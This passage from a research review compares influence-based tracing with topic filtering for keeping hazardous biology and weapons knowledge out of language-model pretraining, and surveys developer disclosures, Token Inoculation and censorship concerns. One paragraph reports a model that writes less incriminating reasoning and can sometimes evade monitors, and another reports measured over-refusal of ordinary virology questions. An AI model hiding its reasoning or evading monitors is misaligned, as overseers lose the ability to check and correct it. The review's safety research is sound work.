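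The ranking was different on real data, where the vector filter gave the best trade-off between instruction-following and "evil" scores. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations in which about 2% to 3% of the messages are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples the filter ranked safest kept the instruction-following score at 67 and held the evil score to 0.8. This improvement is small in absolute terms because all the evil scores were low, but the filter required no influence calculation.

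### Why the results differ

Classifying examples by their text works best when the harmful ones are easy to recognize. A language model could pick out risky financial advice from ordinary conversation, and WildGuard could separate good career advice from bad. An influence score adds noise in these cases because it also reflects words and patterns unrelated to the harm.

If many different examples can produce a behaviour, or the model learned it earlier, there is no small set of examples for either approach to find. This probably happened with OLMo 3's broad habits.

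Influence methods did relatively well on examples whose harm wasn't obvious from the text, such as biased biographies and mistakes in mathematics. They could also rank examples that a classifier scored as equally harmful. However, the gains were often small, and the comparisons didn't always include the best content-based method. For example, a language model prompted to look for mistakes in arithmetic might have found them easily.

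Some of the failures may also come from poor estimates of influence. As Matlin and colleagues note, an unsuccessful removal test can mean either that the theory about the data was wrong or that the calculation was inaccurate. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of several methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text 400 times with different parts of the data left out. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.18 for TrackStar, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.98 for MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of a training run.

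MAGIC has to repeat the training run and save intermediate states, so it needs far more computation than a single pass over the data with a finished model. Quirke and colleagues still suggest such methods for filtering biosecurity knowledge, where accuracy is especially important. The tests on toxic text and harmful advice used the less accurate methods, and more accurate ones might do better.

### The missing comparison on hazardous facts

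No published experiment has directly tested whether fact tracing improves on topic filtering. Such a test would require tracing hazardous facts through a pretraining corpus, removing the documents found, retraining the model and comparing it with one trained on topic-filtered data.

Quirke and colleagues came closest to running this kind of retraining test on hazardous knowledge. They started with the *Deep Ignorance* model trained on strongly filtered data, which contained little knowledge of hazardous biology. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, about 85% from the collection of papers associated with WMDP and the rest from general training data. They then used MAGIC to estimate how much each token helped the model answer WMDP's harder biology questions, removed the 10% of tokens with the highest estimates, and repeated the fine-tuning.

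Removing the most influential data raised the evaluation loss by 0.062, about 21 times the 0.003 increase from removing a random 10% of tokens. This is good evidence that an accurate tracing method can find the text from which a model learns hazardous knowledge, even in a collection that is almost entirely about the subject.

Random removal is a weak baseline. A topic filter would have deleted most of the 85% of the text that came from the WMDP collection, and the experiment doesn't show how much harmless knowledge either approach would have removed. Quirke and colleagues combined all the biology questions into one query, so they traced a subject rather than individual facts. They also report the change in loss but not how many questions the model stopped answering correctly.

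The WMDP collection is also incomplete for such tests. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether long words from the correct answers appeared anywhere in the texts supplied with the benchmark. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model could therefore learn many of the answers from other sources. To test tracing properly, researchers would have to search the whole pretraining corpus.

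Most of the components for a direct test exist. O'Brien and colleagues built the topic filter and trained the comparison models the test would need. Quirke and colleagues include a sample configuration for tracing WMDP biology questions through a pretraining mixture, but they report no retraining based on it. Repeating only one stretch of training, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, would take less compute, though they warn that only simple searches are practical on corpora with billions of documents.

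### Evidence from harmless facts

Retraining tests on harmless facts provide some of the missing evidence. But Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model whose pretraining data probably already contained the facts, so their result is hard to apply to a pretraining corpus.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained their models from scratch, which avoids that problem. They tested 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia. The model trained on all the data got 20.5% of them right, or about 660. When the researchers retrained it without the sentences linked to those facts, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points.

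That figure understates the effect of the removal. The retrained model lost 261 facts, about 40% of those the full model had answered correctly, but it gained roughly 160 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the multiple-choice format. With sentences about Warsaw gone, for example, the model was less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of other countries, so it could correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss most of the losses.

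About 400 facts survived, even though the removal relied on the text and needed no influence scores. It probably missed some sentences because they used unusual forms of a name, and the model may have inferred other facts from the remaining text. On a second corpus with fewer supported facts, accuracy fell by a similar 3.7 points.

Much broader interventions work better. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) suppressed the learning signal tied to named entities in general during pretraining. The resulting models almost completely lost the ability to recall facts without help, but they could still answer questions from a text in the prompt. A developer couldn't use this method to remove only dangerous facts, because it also removes harmless ones. The contrast with Sindlinger and colleagues' result fits the finding in *Deep Ignorance* that broad removal was more reliable than narrow removal.

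### How far behaviour can stand in for knowledge

Toxicity and misalignment differ from factual knowledge, so retraining tests on them could make tracing look better or worse than it would for hazardous facts.

If scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, the weak results of removing toxic documents by influence probably understate how well tracing could work for rare facts. Results on emergent misalignment are limited in a similar way, because a pretrained model has already learned what bad advice looks like. A few hundred examples may be enough to make it give such advice, but they would not be enough to teach it a large body of virology.

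On the other hand, the toxicity queries were unusually good because Coalson and colleagues averaged the gradients of thousands of toxic sentences, which reduces the noise from any one of them. A single fact can be worded in only a few ways, so there are fewer gradients to average. Averaging over many facts would give a clearer signal, but the tracer would then find data about a subject, as a topic filter does.

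Some of these experiments also gave content-based methods an easier task than hazardous science would. A language model can easily tell good career advice from bad, but distinguishing a dangerous virology paper from a useful one can require an expert. Influence scores might help most with such documents, for example by showing which of two similar papers adds more to a model's hazardous knowledge.

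The proportion of harmful data also affects the results. In several of these tests, half of the examples were harmful, so even random removal caught many of them. Pan and colleagues used a more realistic share of about 0.2% and found that influence-based removal missed almost half of the harmful ToxicChat examples, while WildGuard missed slightly more than half and Llama Guard missed about two thirds. In a pretraining corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, those that teach a particular hazardous fact could be thousands of times rarer than 0.2%.

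## What developers do and what researchers recommend

When developers disclose how they keep weapons-related text out of pretraining, they describe topic filters. No developer has publicly reported tracing single facts to their source documents and deleting those. But developers publish little about their training data, so a company may use a filter it hasn't disclosed.

### What language model developers disclose

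The clearest disclosure is OpenAI's model card, or technical document, for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from 2025. According to the card, OpenAI filtered a text dataset of trillions of tokens for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The card's description of the filtering doesn't cover how the filters choose text, how much they removed or what difference they made.

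OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss by retraining it. Because models learn common facts from many documents, halving the text would mostly affect their knowledge of rare findings, whether hazardous or harmless.

It is unclear how well OpenAI's filtering worked. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), a page of short posts by *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, describes OpenAI's results as negative and hard to reconcile with the positive results from Anthropic and *Deep Ignorance*.

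OpenAI is vaguer about its closed models. Its *GPT-5* card mentions "rigorous filtering" to maintain quality and reduce risks, along with classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive material such as sexual content involving a minor. The *GPT-5.6* card repeats the phrase about rigorous filtering. The passage on training data in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is shorter still. It mentions a data processing pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information, and it names no weapons topic. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits part of the model's better behaviour to the composition of its pretraining data, so it does adjust that data for safety reasons, though not necessarily to remove knowledge.

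OpenAI may have been more specific about gpt-oss because filtering matters more for open-weight models. With a closed model, the company can place classifiers between the model and its users.

Anthropic published a detailed filtering experiment in a 2025 post by Chen and colleagues, but the post doesn't say whether any released Claude model used the filter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but that passage doesn't name a topic. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. If Anthropic did filter weapons-related text from that model's training data, the model still had considerable ability in the subject.

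The evidence on Google and Meta is less direct. Rathi and Radford cite reports by both companies as examples of the "basic data filtering" that most leading developers use for safety. Maiwald and colleagues cite Google's Gemma report and Meta's Llama 3 report as examples of filtering out dual-use information. But *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) uses the same Llama report to describe established practice as removing duplicates, personal information, and websites with unsafe, adult or low-quality content. A filter for unsafe websites might catch some weapons-related text but would probably leave most dual-use science in place.

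Other developers have disclosed less, or have left it unclear how well their filters work. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes the model as pretrained on a "general purpose data corpus" and lists safeguards applied after pretraining, such as refusal training and filters on users' requests. Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, stated in 2026 that it had filtered the data for a new Kimi model, according to a discussion on O'Brien's page. News coverage presented the filtering as limiting the model's hacking ability, but the same discussion describes the results on Moonshot's private benchmarks as weak.

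None of these descriptions includes the amount of text a weapons filter removed, so the filters are hard to compare with the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI attributed this secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. She said that large companies have the resources to filter carefully, but that it is unclear whether they do.

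### Biological models that leave out viruses

The makers of biological models have been more open about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues call data filtering "the safeguard of choice" for these models and describe two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

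Both exclusions are topic filters applied to biological sequences instead of text. The developers chose groups of viruses and removed their sequences, without estimating which ones contributed to a model's dangerous knowledge. The excluded groups can still match the hazard fairly closely. Evo 2's developers, for example, kept the sequences of viruses that infect only bacteria.

The developers of ESM3-open reported that the exclusion made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. A separate team showed that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some dual-use abilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no one knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

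Tracing might be useful in biology if a developer wanted to remove data on one dangerous property of a virus family and keep the rest for vaccine research. But related proteins resemble one another, much as paraphrases of a fact do, so a model could learn the property from one that the tracer left in the data.

### What official bodies ask for

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers publish a summary of their training content, but it reveals little about hazardous knowledge. For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including scientific papers and patents, and filtered the text "for quality and safety".

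The form's one section on removing content covers only material that is illegal under EU law. Most dual-use science is legal to publish, so the section doesn't cover it. OpenAI answers that its measures for illegal material may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal files. The form also has an optional space for other information about data processing, where OpenAI entered "N/A". A developer can therefore complete the form without revealing whether or how it filters weapons-related science.

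The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses the evidence for filtering, and the Singapore Consensus calls for shared filters against weapons-relevant content. This is topic filtering, because a category of content defines what to remove. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute worked on *Deep Ignorance* and on the protein experiments.

### Influence as a possible next step

Researchers at or linked to Anthropic have twice suggested selecting data by influence. Chen and colleagues want to try using influence functions instead of classifiers to find the pretraining examples that contribute most to a model's scores on tests of harmful capability. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering data by its influence on a capability, measured with any suitable attribution method.

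Both proposals would judge training data by measuring its effect on the model instead of reading the text, but they would still target hazardous knowledge broadly rather than trace individual facts. A developer could then use a set of test questions as the query, as Quirke and colleagues did with WMDP, and would not need a complete list of dangerous facts.

Rathi and Radford describe an ideal filter as one that would "exactly remove tokens that directly improve dangerous *capabilities*". Their own classifier only approximates this because it detects medical content, so it also removes medical words that don't improve the model's capabilities.

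Even this ideal would not settle what to do about dual-use text. A passage on experimental statistics might improve a dangerous capability slightly and many legitimate ones a great deal. A filter based only on the harmful effect would delete it. A developer would also have to measure the passage's benefits and decide how much of them to give up, as with any other filter.

Influence may have another advantage as models improve. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models much more capable than the ones they trained. The developer of the most advanced model may have no stronger model to label its data, and a weaker one may miss dangerous content in an expert paper. Influence scores come from the model being trained, or a stand-in for it, so they don't require another model to classify the text, but someone still has to write test questions that measure the dangerous capability.

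### Reusable rules and an equal-cost test

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use attribution to discover general rules for choosing data. Their November 2026 position paper reports no new experiments and concerns pretraining data in general, but the argument applies to hazardous text too. A ranking of documents by influence is useful only for the training run that produced it. If researchers can explain what the influential documents have in common, they can turn that explanation into a filter that needs little compute and apply it to other corpora.

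The process they propose would work roughly as follows for the fact that Carleton College is in the USA.

1. Trace the model's answer to influential documents.
2. Look for a property that might explain their influence. Many might be biographies of graduates that mention the college alongside an American state.
3. Test the explanation by removing text with that property and retraining, or by repeating part of the training. Check the target, neighbouring knowledge, safety and general language ability separately, so that a gain on one can't hide serious damage to another.
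4. If the removal works, write the property into a text filter and test it on a corpus that played no part in its discovery.

Matlin and colleagues are careful about what each step can prove. A document that contributed to past learning may matter little in a new run. Removing a document, giving it less weight and replacing the whole data mixture are different changes, so an estimate of one effect doesn't establish the others. Even if the removal works, the explanation for it may be wrong. For example, the biographies might matter because of their writing style, in which case a filter based on place names would fail on the next corpus.

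They propose comparing the resulting rules with methods of choosing data that need less compute, such as classifiers or perplexity scores, while giving every method the same total compute. That total covers indexing and scoring the corpus, trial removals, and training. The time people spend inspecting documents is also capped. Methods that use less compute to choose data can use the rest to train on more text or try other mixtures. By the paper's own standard, its position fails if rules derived from attribution don't outperform these methods on new corpora.

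For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, tracing with a full-size model is estimated to take at least 32,200 chip-hours before the final training run, compared with 2,880 for the topic filter. A test that gave both methods equal compute would therefore be demanding for tracing, because a developer using the filter would have about 29,000 chip-hours left, enough to train the final model for almost three times as long. Reuse could still make tracing practical, since a rule that worked on ten corpora would take about 3,200 chip-hours per corpus to discover, close to the figure for the topic filter.

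Matlin and colleagues accept that experiments requiring fewer resources may often be enough. They expect attribution to be worth the extra resources when a broad category of data contains documents with opposite effects, or when rival explanations would lead to different rules. Dual-use biology could well be such a category, since it mixes papers that teach a hazardous method with papers that only use the same vocabulary. The best result of tracing might then be a better topic filter, which a developer could run without further tracing. Matlin and colleagues also warn that a map from skills to their sources could help someone poison training data or concentrate harmful skills in a model.

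### Filtering as one layer of protection

O'Brien, whose work did much to establish topic filtering, wrote in autumn 2026 that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worried that *Deep Ignorance* had painted "a too rosy picture". One commenter had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution.

O'Brien's change of mind is partly due to AI agents, which have weakened the 2025 paper's argument that a model adds little for an attacker who already has a search tool. O'Brien can write code without help but still gets a great deal done by having agents run experiments around the clock. A model that starts without hazardous knowledge might similarly speed up the work of someone who supplies the right documents.

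O'Brien wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning hazardous knowledge later or reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt, and considers this an unsolved scientific problem. Deleting training data more precisely would not address it.

Rathi and Radford also recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. They argue that filtering could remain useful for very capable models because a model that lacks hazardous knowledge has to work out more of the answer in its written reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more text to check. This depends on the model writing that reasoning down. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when researchers instruct it to.

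For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to train the second version from scratch. Most of a filter's effect comes from the early part of training, so the developer could add the dual-use text back later fairly efficiently, though doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. Access to the full version would also reduce the harm from filtering too broadly, and so reduce the need for precise tracing, although scientists without trusted access would still lack the knowledge that was filtered out.

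### Keeping the knowledge behind a control

A developer of closed models may prefer to keep hazardous knowledge in the model and control who can use it. A filter broad enough to make a model unhelpful with weapons might also remove much of the biology and chemistry that scientists want, and an agent with a search tool could look up some of what the filter removed. Anthropic already controls access in this way. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable, the public version, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

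*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) argues that a model needs hazardous knowledge to refuse well. Dangerous and harmless questions in virology share vocabulary and concepts, so a model that has learned only to refuse tends to refuse both. The paper's method, Token Inoculation, has two stages.

1. During additional pretraining, a special marker appears before each hazardous sentence. An automatic score based on the meaning of the sentence decides which ones to mark. In their main experiments, it marked 40.5% of the WMDP biology collection.
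2. During fine-tuning, the model sees the same 2,000 hazardous questions in two forms. With the marker, it learns to give the answer, and without the marker, it learns to refuse.

The developer never supplies the marker when serving the public, so the model should refuse. When the researchers tested what happens if a user types the marker, the model refused slightly more often.

The table gives their results for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. The general score combines questions on biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology.

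| Method | Hazardous biology answered correctly | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusal training only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal doesn't count as a correct answer. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options, the model refused 88% of the hazardous questions but also 30% of the ordinary virology questions. Refusal training alone made it refuse 48% of the ordinary virology questions.

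They tested their explanation by varying the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100%. Models that had kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions while still answering ordinary virology questions, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made refusals easier to teach, but their models only had to refuse questions about a whole subject, rather than just the dangerous ones.

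Lee and colleagues compared their method with unlearning and refusal training, but not with a filter applied before pretraining. They also assume the attacker never obtains the weights, so the method offers no protection for open-weight models.

Controls on closed models can lapse too, whereas a filter applied to the data before training can't later be switched off by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in these controls on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. The company had not considered these platforms in its risk assessment, and later raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The flaw exposed Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two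 weeks without classifiers to block dangerous biology.

Even a developer who keeps the knowledge could use tracing to choose which sentences to mark. Wrongly marking a sentence would do less harm than wrongly deleting it, because the model would still learn from it, but marking too broadly makes the model refuse some harmless questions too.

### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann warn that the methods developers use to make models safe also serve governments or companies that want to control information. They class removing pretraining data as the deepest of these interventions. Users can sometimes trick a model into giving information it was trained to withhold, but not information it never learned. Removing the data also takes the most resources, so only organizations that can train a large model can do it.

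Chinese companies reportedly filter out "problematic" information before training and build lists of forbidden keywords to comply with state rules. The official newspaper of the Communist Party has also created a collection of approved text. Gaps in public text can affect models from other countries too, because they learn from the same text. Researchers have found that Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, though their developers may not have intended this.

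The objection applies to fact-level removal at least as strongly as to topic filtering. Ball and Hackemann note that keyword and website filters can fairly easily remove specific facts or historical events, while classifiers can remove more abstract viewpoints. A censor could use an accurate tracer to remove a model's knowledge of a single massacre or corruption case. Users would soon notice if a model knew nothing about a country's politics, but they might not notice one missing event if the model answered everything else normally.

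Developers have a legitimate reason to keep a list of dangerous facts secret, but a censor could give the same reason for hiding a list of embarrassing facts. This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer is removing hazardous knowledge or censoring. A published sample of a topic filter's keywords gives them at least some idea of what the filter targets.

Repetition offers some protection, because a widely reported event would be as hard to erase from a large international corpus as any other common fact. Local events that appear in only a few documents would be much easier to remove, especially for a government that also controls its country's press.

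Ball and Hackemann do not want safety research to stop. They acknowledge that a government can already censor AI by banning foreign models, and that courts in democracies may prevent some abuses. They recommend competition between developers, better public awareness, and disclosure of training methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They also call for standard tests that auditors could run without the developer's cooperation to measure what a model suppresses. Such a test could detect a missing topic with a modest sample of questions, but an auditor would have to think to ask about a single missing fact to find it.
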